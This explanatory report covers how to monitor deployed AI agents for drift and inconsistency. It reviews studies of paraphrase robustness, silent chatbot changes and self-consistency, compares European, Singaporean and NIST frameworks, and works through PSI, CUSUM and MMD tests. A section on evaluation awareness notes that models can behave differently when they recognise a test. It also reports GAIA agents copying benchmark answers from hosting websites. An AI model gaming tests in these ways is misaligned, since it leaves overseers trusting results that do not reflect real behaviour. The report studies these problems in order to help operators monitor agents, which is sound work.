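To test how wording affects agents, Rabanser and colleagues had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task. They divided each agent's accuracy on the paraphrases by its accuracy on the originals, capping the score at 1. Scores in the tracker range from 0.76 to 0.96. The team also deliberately made tools fail, for example by returning errors, and 13 of the 15 agents scored at least 0.92 on that test. Many agents therefore scored higher on the tool-failure test than on the paraphrase test.

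Rewording hurt agents more on GAIA than on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline agent in τ-bench has only a few sensible sequences of actions, so a slight misreading matters little. On the open web, the same misreading can lead to a different search, different pages and a different answer.

The score compares only totals, so it can miss many changes. Suppose an agent solves 80 of 100 tasks in their original wording. After rewording, it fails 15 of those 80 and solves 15 that it had failed before. It would still score a perfect 1, even though the wording changed the result on 30 tasks. Claude 3 Haiku scored a perfect 1 for wording on τ-bench with an accuracy of 20.5%. A tester who wants to know whether wording affects individual customers has to compare the results task by task.

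The same method works for other changes that should make no difference, such as translating a request or changing the customer's name. A translation can alter the meaning, so someone who speaks both languages should check it before anyone attributes a difference to the agent. Testing names takes many runs because chance alone can produce a difference. If an agent approves 90% of requests whatever the name, and each of two names is run five times, their approval counts will differ 54% of the time.

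### The same chatbot on the web and through an API

Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, tested whether chatbots give the same judgement through different interfaces. They asked models to rate the scientific credibility of a claim from 0 to 100. The claim, based on the work of the ethnonationalist writer Frank Salter, was that ethnic groups have shared genetic interests that migration threatens. Mainstream evolutionary biologists reject it. As a check, the models also rated a basic fact about evolution, which averaged 95–100, and a long-refuted theory of inheritance, which scored 0–5.

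On the web, Grok 4's ratings of Salter's claim ranged from 10 to 92 in late October and early November 2025, and from 70 to 75 about two weeks later. Through the API, the average rating was 24.8 both times. Sampling variation can't plausibly explain the change on the web, so xAI had almost certainly altered something there.

Scarso and colleagues call the change a "silent patch". On 7 November, between the two rounds of tests, Elon Musk reposted a message about an update to Grok's system prompts, but xAI published no official account. A switch to another model could also explain the results. Later that month, Grok 4 Fast gave the claim 70 in all 20 API runs, close to the new web average of 71. Scarso and colleagues couldn't see which model or prompt the website was using, so their data don't show which explanation is correct.

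By February 2026 the web version had changed again. Grok 4.1 Fast still averaged 75 through the API, but on the web it answered 0 in 13 of 15 runs and gave 40 and 42 in the other two. That spread makes the web average of 5.5 misleading.

Other companies' models also scored differently between interfaces, but the gaps were smaller and not always in the same direction. In February, Gemini 3 Pro averaged 15.0 through the API and 35.7 on the web, while GPT-5.2 averaged 20.0 and 20.6. In November, GPT-4.1 had scored 34.7 through the API and 12.6 on the web.

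The websites' own system prompts, filters or tools may explain some of these gaps. Scarso and colleagues also set the temperature to zero for the API but could not do so on the web, so the web answers would probably have varied more anyway. The differences in average scores are therefore better evidence than the differences in spread. The study covers only one contested claim, and other questions may produce smaller gaps.

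### Do moral judgements hold on a retest?

Two models sometimes refused to give a racial theory a credibility score, a decision that is partly a moral judgement. Claude Opus 4.1 was consistent within each interface but not between them. On the web, it refused in all 15 runs in November, saying that a number would lend the claim scientific credibility. Through the API, the same version gave a score of 25 in all 20 runs.

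GPT-5.1 Chat was inconsistent within a single interface. Through the API at temperature zero, it refused to rate the claim in 6 of 20 runs in November. In February it refused in 3 of 20, a drop small enough to be chance. A tester who asked only once in November would have had a 70% chance of seeing no refusal. The model's average score of about 17 excludes the refusals, so it makes the model look more willing to rate the claim than it was.

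Neither model's successors refused to score the claim. Claude Opus 4.5, tested through the API, and Claude Opus 4.6, tested on the web, both gave it 15, and GPT-5.2 Chat gave it a score in all 20 runs. A moral judgement can therefore stay the same when a tester repeats the question the same afternoon, yet change in the next version. Similarly, in the earlier study of GPT-3.5, few opinion survey answers changed between two runs of one version, and many more changed between versions.

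A retest of moral judgements therefore needs to record refusals separately from answers and repeat each question both within and across model versions. It should also include reworded questions, because a model could give the same verdict on a familiar dilemma every time without applying the underlying principle to a new one.

### Does a model agree with its own earlier work?

Many agents review their own output. For example, a coding agent may write a patch and then check it for mistakes. This works only if the model applies the same standards in both roles. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested whether models do this in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, using 10 models and 491 concepts from fields such as medicine and finance.

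In each test, a model produced something to meet a given condition, then judged whether it did. For example, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" would be the right answer, then answered the new question. If it chose another option, it had contradicted itself, and nobody needed to know the right answer to detect this.

Some agreement happens by chance, so Mancoridis and Hitzig rescaled the scores so that 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. On a yes-or-no question, where chance is 50%, a model that agrees with itself 80% of the time scores 0.6. Models averaged 0.89 at recognising their own valid examples of a concept, but scored 0.60 when they had to produce a list of true examples and then judge it.

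Results also varied widely between models. In one test, the model wrote a right answer with a deliberately wrong reason and then had to identify the fault. GPT-4o's responses were consistent every time, while GPT-5's were no more consistent than chance (a score of −0.05). Sampling variation probably explains only a small part of such contradictions. When Mancoridis and Hitzig repeated 200 tests five times each, an average of 92% of the runs matched the most common result for that test.

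Agreement didn't mean a model's work was sound. Models that agreed with themselves more also tended to repeat more of a set of medical mistakes that doctors had identified. This evidence is weak because it comes from only ten models, and because within a single model, greater agreement on a concept didn't predict more mistakes on it. Mancoridis and Hitzig also acknowledge that their tests don't fully separate consistency from a tendency to say yes, and a reviewer that approves everything will usually agree with the writer without catching any errors.

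### When the setting looks like a test

A test is itself a setting, and a model may behave differently in it if it recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Some models remark in their written reasoning that a task looks like an evaluation. Such a remark is good evidence that the model has recognised a test, but models don't write down everything that influences their answers, so a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Recognising a test doesn't always change a model's behaviour. To find out whether it does, a tester can run a task with and without obvious signs of a test, repeating each version often enough to allow for sampling variation.

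Removing all the signs of a test is difficult. Princeton found that its GAIA setup had been revealing the test to agents. Some file paths included the benchmark's name, and one file that agents could open contained the correct answer. In many cases, an agent went straight to a website that hosted the benchmark's answers. The team removed the name and the answers from the files and blocked common websites that host the benchmark.

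This shows how a test can give a false picture of consistency. An agent that copies the right answer in all five runs gets a perfect score for outcome consistency, but its operator learns nothing about how it will behave when there is no answer to copy. The agents may have cheated because looking up the answer was the easiest way to complete the task, rather than because they recognised a test.

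## What monitoring do ethics frameworks recommend?

Operators who know how much an agent varies from run to run must still decide what to record, how often to retest, and who steps in when the results change. Laws answer some of these questions, but much of the advice is voluntary. UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and the OECD AI Principles are broad statements of principle adopted by governments. ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for how an organisation manages AI, IEEE standards cover ethics in system design, and the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a general guide to managing risk. Two other documents, one European and one from Singapore, show how such principles can be turned into guidance for the people who run a particular system, though they treat change after release quite differently.

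### Europe's self-assessment questions

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by the independent High-Level Expert Group on AI, require trustworthy AI to be lawful, ethical and robust. Engineers need to know what robustness means in practice before they can test for it, so the group also drew up a list of questions, tried it out with companies in the second half of 2019, and revised it. The group published the revised list as *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020), a form that an organisation fills in about its own system.

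Most of the questions about behaviour after release come under technical robustness. The group asks whether the organisation monitors if the system meets its intended goals, whether it has tested which conditions affect reproducibility, and whether it keeps logs to check reliability. It also asks whether the organisation has a tested fallback plan and a way to decide when a change to the system merits a new safety review. Under transparency, it asks whether the organisation can trace a decision back to the model and data behind it, which would let the organisation check whether a refusal in June came from the same agent that it tested in January.

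Several of these questions are about drift, though none uses the word. For example, the group asks whether the organisation continuously assesses the quality of its input data, and suggests automatic checks for missing values, gaps in supply and faulty sensors. Those checks would catch broken data but not every kind of data drift. When the hospital in the earlier example opened a surgical ward, its sepsis alerts would have become much less reliable even if the new patients' records had been complete and correct.

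Another question is whether the system's own operation could invalidate the data or assumptions behind its training. Suppose a refund agent has learned that requests mentioning a gift are often fraudulent, so it refuses most of them. Dishonest customers soon stop mentioning gifts. The word then appears mainly in honest requests, which the agent wrongly refuses because of concept drift that its own refusals helped cause.

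The group also warns that accuracy may be the wrong thing to monitor, and suggests looking at false positives, false negatives and the F1 score, which combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of real cases caught. In the hospital example, an operator who tracked only accuracy or the rate of false alarms among patients without sepsis would have missed the problem. After the ward opened, accuracy rose slightly and the false alarm rate stayed the same, but the F1 score would have fallen from 0.59 to 0.24.

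Self-consistency appears in the list as reproducibility and as "stable and reliable behaviour". The group asks whether critical decisions depend on such behaviour and whether the testing is strict enough for those decisions. It does not suggest how many times to repeat a test or how much variation to accept.

The list does not set a timetable either. Organisations should assess risks, inputs and outputs "continuously", but each organisation decides what that means. The group recommends that a mixed team, including developers, lawyers, managers and front-line staff, complete the list together. It also describes three degrees of human oversight, from a person who can intervene in every decision to one who oversees the whole system and decides when to use it.

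The main weakness of the list is that an organisation can truthfully answer yes while doing very little. A shop has a process for monitoring its agent whether it repeats its tests every night or once a year. The group does not guarantee that a system assessed with the list meets the seven requirements behind the questions. The list also dates from July 2020, and some questions suit the classifiers of that time better than agents. One, for instance, is about handling results with a low confidence score, which a refund agent may never produce.

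### Singapore's framework for agents

At Davos on 22 January 2026, Singapore's minister for digital development, Josephine Teo, launched a framework written specifically for AI agents. The ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), describes it as guidance to organisations. After feedback from more than 60 companies, the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) released version 1.5 of the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) in May and updated it in June. The additions include advice on managing changes and on checking whether human reviewers are still paying attention.

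IMDA recommends that organisations log what their agents do, giving priority to risky actions such as payments and database changes. It also recommends monitoring an agent's exchanges with users, its tool calls and its reasoning separately, to find where a failure began. IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain its actions, so the record of tool calls is better evidence of what the agent did.

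An organisation should also decide in advance what will set off an alert. It can use statistics to find unusual behaviour, have other agents watch for anomalies, or set fixed limits, such as a maximum number of repeated tool calls in a given time. It should plan a response to each type of alert. A minor one can wait for a scheduled review, while a serious one may require halting the agent until a person has looked at it. If an agent malfunctions catastrophically, the organisation should consider shutting it down and switching to a fallback.

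Alerts like these are good at catching single bad actions, such as an attempt to open a forbidden database. They are much worse at catching drift, such as the refund agent's fall in approvals, which an operator can find only by comparing rates.

In a single sentence at the end of its section on monitoring, IMDA advises organisations to keep testing after deployment, to check that the system still does its job and that neither "model drift" nor a change in its surroundings has affected it. IMDA doesn't define drift there or say how often to test or how large a change should count. It is more specific about self-consistency, which it calls stability. It recommends running the same tests several times before deployment, with small variations where needed, to see whether the same inputs produce consistent outputs. Operators who keep those results have part of what they need to recognise drift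 later, because the results show how much the agent varied when nothing had changed.

In its framework, IMDA describes testing before deployment as a useful baseline, but it also recommends gradual rollouts, which can make an early baseline misleading. GovTech, the government's technology agency, gave coding agents to its own employees first, on low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. It is now extending them to other agencies and later to contractors. This is a sensible way to limit harm, but the people, the tasks and eventually the tools all change between phases, so a rise in failures could come from data drift, a harness change or both. GovTech would need to repeat a fixed set of tests in each phase to tell which.

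#### Who is responsible, and for which changes?

IMDA is clearer than the European group about who does what. In its example, senior leaders set the goals, limits and escalation rules, product teams test and monitor the agent, security teams look for weaknesses, and users report faults. The organisation that deploys the agent stays accountable even if a supplier built it. IMDA recommends that organisations ask suppliers for logs of tool calls and for contract terms on matters such as performance, and that they narrow the agent's use if the supplier can't offer enough. A small shop probably won't get such terms from a model provider, though a large bank may.

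In one of the framework's case studies, which deals with silent changes, PwC Singapore uses agents to draft sections of internal reports. The team that built the application watches for changes to the underlying model and manages updates, so the people who use the drafts don't have to. A separate owner remains accountable for how the firm uses the application. This is a good division of work, because users of ChatGPT and Claude Code noticed real faults but could not have worked out what caused them.

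IMDA suggests reviewing the system again after a change to a model or tool, a move into a new area of work, a fall in performance, or a new regulation. The depth of the review depends on the risk. Minor changes "such as prompt refinements" can get a light review, while a new model or greater autonomy may need a full one.

Classing prompt refinements as minor is risky, as the incidents with Claude Code and Grok showed. IMDA warns that small modifications can have large effects in complex systems, but Anthropic's promise to run broad evaluations on every change to its system prompt is stricter and probably better.

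Some drift can be fixed outside the model. Cyber Sierra, a Singaporean company, built an agent that fills in security questionnaires from a client's past answers and policy documents. During development, the agent made mistakes because some of those documents had expired. The company added version numbers and expiry dates to the source material and restricted the agent to current documents. The fix required no retraining, and testing the model alone would not have revealed the problem.

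#### Watching the reviewers

Human review can also become less careful over time. IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or modify an agent's actions and how long they take. A low rejection rate or very quick reviews may mean that reviewers approve everything without checking it.

These numbers can be hard to interpret when the agent is also changing. Suppose an agent makes mistakes in 2% of decisions and its reviewers catch 80% of them, so they reject 1.6% of all decisions. A year later the agent makes twice as many mistakes, but the reviewers are tired and catch only 40%. They still reject 1.6% of decisions, but the share that are wrong and get through has risen from 0.4% to 2.4%. To notice this, the organisation would need someone else to recheck a random sample of the approved decisions.

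The two documents compare as follows:

| | High-Level Expert Group on AI | IMDA |
|---|---|---|
| What to watch | Goals, risks, accuracy, bias, quality of inputs and outputs | Actions, tool calls and reasoning, above all in risky tasks |
| Who watches | The organisation decides | Product teams, with leaders setting escalation rules |
| How often | Continuously, with no interval | Continuously, plus regular audits with no set interval |
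| Baseline | Intended goals and expected ranges | Tests before deployment |
| Response to a deviation | Safe stop, fallback plan, possible new review | Scheduled review, halt or shutdown, with a change review |
| Drift | Implied | Named as "model drift" |
| Self-consistency | Reproducibility and stable behaviour | Stability under repeated tests |

### Turning reliability into a routine

Together, the two documents contain most of the parts of a working routine, though neither sets out exact daily steps. Suppose a shop writes 200 test requests, half of them valid under its returns policy and half not, and runs each one ten times in January. The agent approves 97% of the valid requests and 2% of the invalid ones. As its baseline, the shop records the approval rates, both overall and for each request, along with the date, model snapshot, system prompt, tools and harness version. It also keeps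 the written policy as a second baseline, because an agent that was wrong in January could keep making the same mistakes.

The shop next has to decide how much change it can tolerate. If it receives 1,000 valid refund requests a week and the agent approves 97% of them, 30 customers are wrongly refused. The staff can handle up to 50 such cases, so the shop sets its first threshold at 95%. If the approval rate falls below that, someone investigates by the next working day. At 90%, people take over the refund decisions until the agent is fixed. The 95% threshold also has to allow for chance, since a sample of test runs may fall below it even if the agent hasn't changed.

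Testing only after known updates would miss silent ones, so the shop also repeats the tests every week. It should send them through the website customers use, because tests through the API would have missed all three Claude Code problems. Running each request five times makes 1,000 runs a week, which costs $30 at three cents a run.

Checking real decisions takes more work than running the weekly tests. But the tests can't show that customers have begun sending different requests, or that the right answers have changed. Rechecking 100 real decisions a week, at three minutes each, takes five hours. The reviewer can only do this if the agent's log contains the request, the tool calls, the decision and the version of the system. IMDA also recommends preventing anyone from deleting the records of failures.

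Customer complaints are easier to collect, but they mostly reveal wrongful refusals, since a customer who wrongly receives $200 has no reason to write in. If an update made the agent too generous, complaints might fall.

Tests of consistency between users need some cases where the answer should change. In another of IMDA's case studies, the property company City Developments Limited has an internal agent that answers questions about its business, and different employees are allowed to see different data. The consultancy Knovel Engineering tested the agent with seven user accounts across four business areas. Its testers asked for restricted information indirectly over several turns, then compared the answers with those an authorised account received. An agent that gave every user the same answers would have failed the test. The refund shop could test requests that differ only in the customer's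 name alongside requests that differ in the date of purchase, which can affect whether a refund is due.

Finally, one named person needs to receive the results and have the authority to switch the agent off. Agreeing on the thresholds beforehand makes that person's job easier. OpenAI had no such threshold for sycophancy when some of its testers had doubts about the GPT-4o update.

### What practitioners told NIST

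The fullest account of why such routines are difficult is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also known as NIST AI 800-4. It collects the problems that practitioners and researchers describe, but sets no requirements and does not endorse a method.

The center held three online workshops in April and May 2025. One was for 33 federal staff, one for 26 invited experts from outside government, and one for 157 people who included model developers, companies that deploy AI, evaluators and academics. The hosts took notes instead of recording, and two reviewers sorted the statements by theme. The team also reviewed 87 papers. To draft its categories, it asked three language models to sort the abstracts of the first 23 papers, revised the results, and then had workshop participants criticise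 them. It ended up with six:

| Category | Question | What a refund shop might check |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Approval rates on test requests |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Outages and slow replies |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, and is its output good? | Whether customers understand a refusal |
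| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Attempts to trick the agent into paying |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws, rules and directives? | Whether refunds respect consumer law |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Effects on staff and on poorer customers |

Drift belongs mainly under functionality, but Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. For example, Anthropic's server faults in 2025 were operational, but users experienced them as worse answers. If separate teams monitor the servers and the answers, each may have only part of the explanation for a problem.

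Workshop participants spoke relatively more about human factors than the papers did, while the papers covered security more. Both covered operations and compliance less. Discussions of functionality were mostly about how to monitor it, since what to monitor depends on how the system is used. Discussions of compliance were mostly about what to monitor.

#### Why drift is hard to detect

Participants often had nothing firm to compare later behaviour with. One asked whether anyone had established performance baselines, and others wanted thresholds that would trigger a review or correction. The refund shop could set its thresholds because it knew how many complaints it could handle, but a company whose agent writes market research has no such obvious number.

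A baseline of correct answers is even harder to obtain. Dolin and colleagues, whose paper is in the review, write that the correct labels for live data are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". In the hospital, doctors may confirm sepsis only days after the alert, and in the shop, nobody may ever learn that a refund was fraudulent. Without the correct answers, an operator can see that an agent's decisions have changed but not whether they have become worse.

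Some changes also take a long time to become visible. Tracking them requires extra logging and many months of comparable records, and the cost comes long before the benefit. Participants repeatedly mentioned the expense of monitoring, particularly for agents that work on long tasks. They also had trouble finding qualified people to do it.

Even with good records, practitioners were unsure how to recognise drift. "How to detect when a model becomes stale?" one asked. Another wondered what happens to drift monitoring when operators respond to its results more quickly. These responses can hide drift. If the shop adjusts its system prompt every time the approval rate slips, the rate may stay at 97% all year while the provider's model changes. The January baseline then no longer describes the current system. Testing a saved copy of the old prompt alongside the current one would show how much of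 the stability came from the adjustments.

Many obstacles also applied to other kinds of monitoring. Developers, hosting companies and deployers each hold only part of the information, and privacy law or contracts may stop them from sharing it. Logs are scattered across systems. Some employees use AI tools through personal accounts, which their employer can't monitor. Pop-up surveys tend to go unanswered or attract only unhappy users. Participants also mentioned Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less useful once people try to score well on it. If the shop rewarded its engineers for a high score on the 200 test requests, they could tune the prompt until it worked well on those requests but not on others.

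Participants were also unsure who should monitor, who should fix the problems found, and whether to monitor on fixed dates or after particular events. One asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" The same question could be asked of both the European list and Singapore's framework.

The report is better evidence that these problems exist than of how common they are. The participants were already interested in monitoring, many were invited, and some topics may have come up often because they were easy to discuss. The evidence is also getting old, since the papers stop at June 2025, before Anthropic's server faults and most of the experiments on drifting agents. IMDA has since published advice on alerts and change reviews, so the complaint that no practical guidance exists is now somewhat less true. But its framework leaves operators to choose baselines, thresholds and intervals, which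 is where the workshop participants wanted the most help.

### Should a framework specify the method?

A common complaint is that frameworks call for monitoring without explaining how to do it. Workshop participants raised this complaint, and it appears in several of the papers that Rao and colleagues reviewed. *Post-Deployment Observability as a Foundation for Well-Being-Aligned Human–AI Co-Evolution* (Skumanich and Kim, 2026) likewise finds limited guidance on how institutions should monitor generative AI and interpret what they see.

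Skumanich and Kim's own proposal shows how hard the gap is to fill. Institutions would watch for sudden changes in the volume of AI output, repeated use of similar text, persistent artificial personas, and content that spreads from one platform to another. They would compare these signals with what they expect, and people would review anything unusual. Skumanich and Kim describe the design as conceptual and, like the frameworks, leave the thresholds to context.

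Their signals would also mix drift in a system with changes in how people use it. Output may jump because a model has become wordier or because a company has hired more staff. To protect privacy, they track only aggregate patterns, not individual users. This is reasonable, but it makes faults that affect few people easy to miss, such as the Claude Code bug that appeared only after an hour of inactivity.

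Defenders of general frameworks reply that no single method could suit every use. Rao and colleagues also report this view, and list dependence on context among the barriers to monitoring. If the refund shop's correct approvals fall by two percentage points, it has 20 more unhappy customers a week, whom it can repay. If the hospital's model catches two percentage points fewer of its sepsis cases, two more patients in every 1,000 go without a warning. A tool that suggests slogans may have no correct answers to count. Detailed methods also become outdated quickly. Manheim and colleagues, whose paper is also in the review, expect standards written today to be insufficient within a year.

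The reply is convincing about numbers but much less convincing about procedure. A shop, a hospital and an advertising agency need different thresholds, but each can write down before release what it will compare, how many times it will run each test, how often it will repeat the tests, what change will trigger a review, and who will decide what to do. A framework could require these details without setting any thresholds itself. It would be much harder to satisfy the European list with an unsupported yes if organisations had to provide these details instead of saying whether they have a process.

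Extra procedure can create paperwork that nobody uses. One workshop participant complained that approval for simple field studies could take months, by which time the technology had moved on. The amount of procedure should therefore depend on what the system can do. In another of IMDA's case studies, the drug company MSD sorts its agents into five levels according to factors such as their permissions and the amount of human oversight. Agents at the lowest levels get a light review, those in the middle go through an impact assessment, and those at the top will also need software that enforces the company's rules while the agent runs. MSD's staff can use these levels to judge how closely to examine an agent, but they still have to decide how much change in its behaviour is too much.

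## How is drift detected and measured?

To monitor an agent, an operator chooses a baseline, fixes a probe set, runs each probe several times, compares the results with the baseline, sets an alarm, and investigates when the alarm goes off. The refund shop already does a rough version of this. Its baseline is January's test results and its written returns policy, and every week it runs 200 test requests five times each. It still needs a way to tell how large a difference between two weeks must be to indicate a real change.

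### Past behaviour or a published standard?

Past behaviour is the easier baseline, because the shop can compare January's decisions with June's without knowing which were right. Checking against a written standard also reveals mistakes the system was already making in January, but someone has to judge each decision, and the standard's owner can rewrite it.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company rewrote in October 2026, publicly describes how its models should behave, so it is an obvious baseline for monitoring ChatGPT. However, it is partly a target, because *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that it usually describes behaviour zero to three months ahead of the present. Models fall short of the Spec partly because training lags behind the text, and partly because training can accidentally teach the wrong thing or miss unusual situations. A model that departs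 from the Spec has therefore not necessarily drifted.

OpenAI's October revision of its Model Spec, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, reorganised the document around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI also dropped most of the rules on style and added guidance on using past chats and memories (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in practice. But "be curious" no longer has its own section, so a tester who had been grading replies for curiosity lost most of the standard they were using. OpenAI also moved the principle on controlling side effects from the root level to the user level, so users can now override it.

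If a user explicitly tells an agent to ignore side effects and it deletes some old files while finishing its task, a strict grader might count the deletion as a violation under the earlier version but as compliance under the new one. The practical difference may be small, since Mowshowitz reports that Claude Opus, when asked about this change, said users could already do much the same.

A tester can separate a change in the model from a change in the standard by keeping old replies and grading them again. Suppose the share of replies that comply with each version of a standard looks like this:

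| Replies from | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| September | 92% | 88% |
| November | 90% | 94% |

The model's compliance with the old version fell two points and its compliance with the new version rose six, but someone who grades each month by the version then in force sees only a rise from 92% to 94%. September's unchanged replies also score four points lower under the new version. OpenAI has met this problem in its own tests. With its March article it released test scenarios covering as much of the Spec as possible, and a chart on which newer models comply better. OpenAI thinks most of that improvement is real, but acknowledges a small effect from judging older models by more recent policies.

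The Spec also describes only the model, not the rest of the deployed system. Other developers have begun to publish similar documents, but *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) finds little independent guidance on how to write them.

An operator who compares an agent with its past behaviour has to choose which period to use. Comparing each week with the one before works well for catching sudden changes but can miss slow ones. If the shop's agent approves half a percentage point fewer valid requests each week, its approval rate falls from 97% to 87% in 20 weeks, and no single weekly change looks unusual. Comparing every week with January would reveal the fall, so the shop should do both.

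January's results also become outdated if the agent remembers its work. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found that many rely on a system staying the same until someone changes it. An agent that stores notes about past cases can behave differently within weeks without any update. The researchers recommend deciding in advance when test evidence expires and who is responsible for it. The shop could run its probes on a fresh copy of the agent and on a copy with its current memory. If only the second copy's results differ from January's, the memory is probably the cause.

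### Keeping the probes useful

A probe set has to stay the same long enough to allow comparisons, but fixed questions become less useful as developers train on them or engineers tune prompts to them. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *Machine Psychometrics*, compare this to teaching to the test and argue that testers should generate new, varied probes for each round. Their proposal is conceptual, and if an agent does worse on new questions, the reason may be that they are harder.

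The shop can manage this by changing only part of the set. Each quarter it might replace 40 of its 200 requests, and run the old 40 and the new 40 side by side for a week. If the agent approves 97% of the valid old requests and 94% of the valid new ones, the shop knows that the new ones are about three points harder and can allow for that later. It should also keep some of the original requests so that it can always compare results directly with January's.

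### Comparing the mix of actions

One simple check is whether the agent still takes each type of action about as often as before. The *population stability index* (PSI) puts a number on this. Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, a paper on managing the risks of AI agents in finance, list it among the standard tests for drift. If pᵢ is the share of action i in the baseline and qᵢ its share now, then

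PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

By convention, a PSI below 0.1 counts as little change and one above 0.25 as a large change. Suppose an agent used to approve 70% of requests, refer 20% to a manager and refuse 10%. It now approves 60%, refers 20% and refuses 20%.

| Action | Before | After | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 70% | 60% | −0.1 × ln(0.6/0.7) = 0.015 |
| Refer | 20% | 20% | 0 |
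| Refuse | 10% | 20% | 0.1 × ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.069 |
| Total | | | 0.085 |

Refusals have doubled, but the index is still below the first alert level. Because the index treats all actions alike, an operator who cares most about refusals should track their rate separately.

The customary PSI levels also do not depend on the number of decisions. With 100 decisions in each period, an unchanged agent would produce a difference at least this large about 13% of the time, by a standard chi-squared test. With 1,000 in each period, it would do so about one time in a billion. The PSI is 0.085 in both cases. Because the PSI measures the size of a change in the mix, it needs to be paired with a significance test.

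Like any comparison of totals, the PSI also misses changes that cancel out, so the shop should compare its probe results request by request as well.

To check whether a quantity such as reply length has changed between two periods, an operator can use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test compares the share of replies below each possible length in the two periods and takes the largest gap. If 30% of January's replies and 55% of June's are shorter than 50 words, the largest gap is at least 0.25. With 100 replies in each period, a gap above about 0.19 is significant at the 5% level.

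### How many runs are enough?

Suppose the shop wants to notice if its agent's success rate falls from 90% to 85%. It can compare two samples of n runs each, one from before and one from after. At the usual 5% significance level, and with an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size (80% *power*), it needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. With p₁ = 0.90 and p₂ = 0.85, the required sample is 7.84 × 0.2175 / 0.0025, or about 680 runs per period. The shop would then treat an observed fall of more than about 3.5 percentage points as significant, and a true five-point fall would produce an observed fall that large 80% of the time. With only 100 runs per period, the observed fall would have to exceed nine points, and the shop would miss a true five-point fall more than 80% of the time.

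Smaller changes are much more expensive to find, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of runs:

| Change in success rate | Runs needed per period | Cost per period at 3 cents a run |
|---|---|---|
| 90% to 80% | 200 | $6 |
| 90% to 85% | 680 | $20 |
| 90% to 87.5% | 2,500 | $75 |

The formula assumes independent trials. If the shop ran the same ten requests 68 times each, it would learn little about the rest of its customers' requests. To measure how the agent handles requests in general, it needs many different ones. If the shop only wants to know whether the agent has changed on a fixed probe set, repeated runs are fine, and it may need fewer than 680. For example, an agent that always succeeds on 80% of the probes and succeeds half the time on the other 20% has an overall success rate of 90%, but its total number of successes varies less from week to week than if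 every probe had a 90% chance of success.

A large baseline sample is worth collecting at the start, because nobody can run a model version again once its provider retires it.

### Adding up small shifts

A weekly test uses only that week's data, and at the 5% level it raises two or three false alarms a year on an unchanged agent. A *CUSUM* (cumulative sum) chart, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954, instead accumulates evidence from week to week.

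Half of the shop's 1,000 weekly runs use valid requests. At the January approval rate of 97%, the agent wrongly refuses about 15 of these 500. Suppose the shop wants to detect a fall to 96%, which would mean about 20 wrongful refusals. It picks the midpoint, 17.5, as its reference value. If xₜ is the number of wrongful refusals in week t, the running total is

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + xₜ − 17.5)

In an ordinary week xₜ is below 17.5, so the total shrinks or stays at zero. After a lasting change, most weeks add something. The shop sets off an alarm when the total passes 12. Here the agent changes after the second week:

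| Week | Wrongful refusals in 500 runs | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 0 |
| 2 | 17 | 0 |
| 3 | 21 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 19 | 5 |
| 5 | 17 | 4.5 |
| 6 | 22 | 9 |
| 7 | 21 | 12.5 (alarm) |

Breaching the shop's existing limit, a 95% approval rate, would take at least 26 wrongful refusals in one week, and no week comes close. On average, the CUSUM chart would detect a fall in the approval rate to 96% in about five weeks, while the 95% limit would take about nine. Both would give a false alarm roughly once every three or four years. Either method would catch a sudden collapse in the first week, so the chart has no advantage there.

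The shop has to choose the reference value and the alarm level before it looks at the data. Raising the alarm level makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. The chart above detects only an increase in wrongful refusals, so the shop would need a second chart to detect an agent that has started approving too many invalid requests.

### Comparing whole answers

Approvals and refusals are easy to count, but many agents write free text. *Model equality testing*, a method by Gao, Liang and Guestrin, checks whether two sets of answers could have come from the same distribution. It uses a similarity score k, which is higher the more alike two answers are. If x and x′ are two answers from before, and y and y′ two from after, the distance between the distributions is

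MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y)

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is close to zero if nothing has changed, because answers from different periods are then as similar as answers from the same period. For the refund agent, let k be 1 if two decisions match and 0 otherwise. Before the update, the agent approved 90% of identical requests, so two runs matched 82% of the time. After the update, it approved 80%, so two runs matched 68% of the time. A run from before the update matched one from after it 74% of the time. The distance is 0.82 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.74 = 0.02. For text, Gao and colleagues count the token positions at which two answers differ.

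The method doesn't need access to the model's internals or known correct answers, but it does need a lot of text. Repeating ordinary benchmarks is also expensive. The DailyBench project tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

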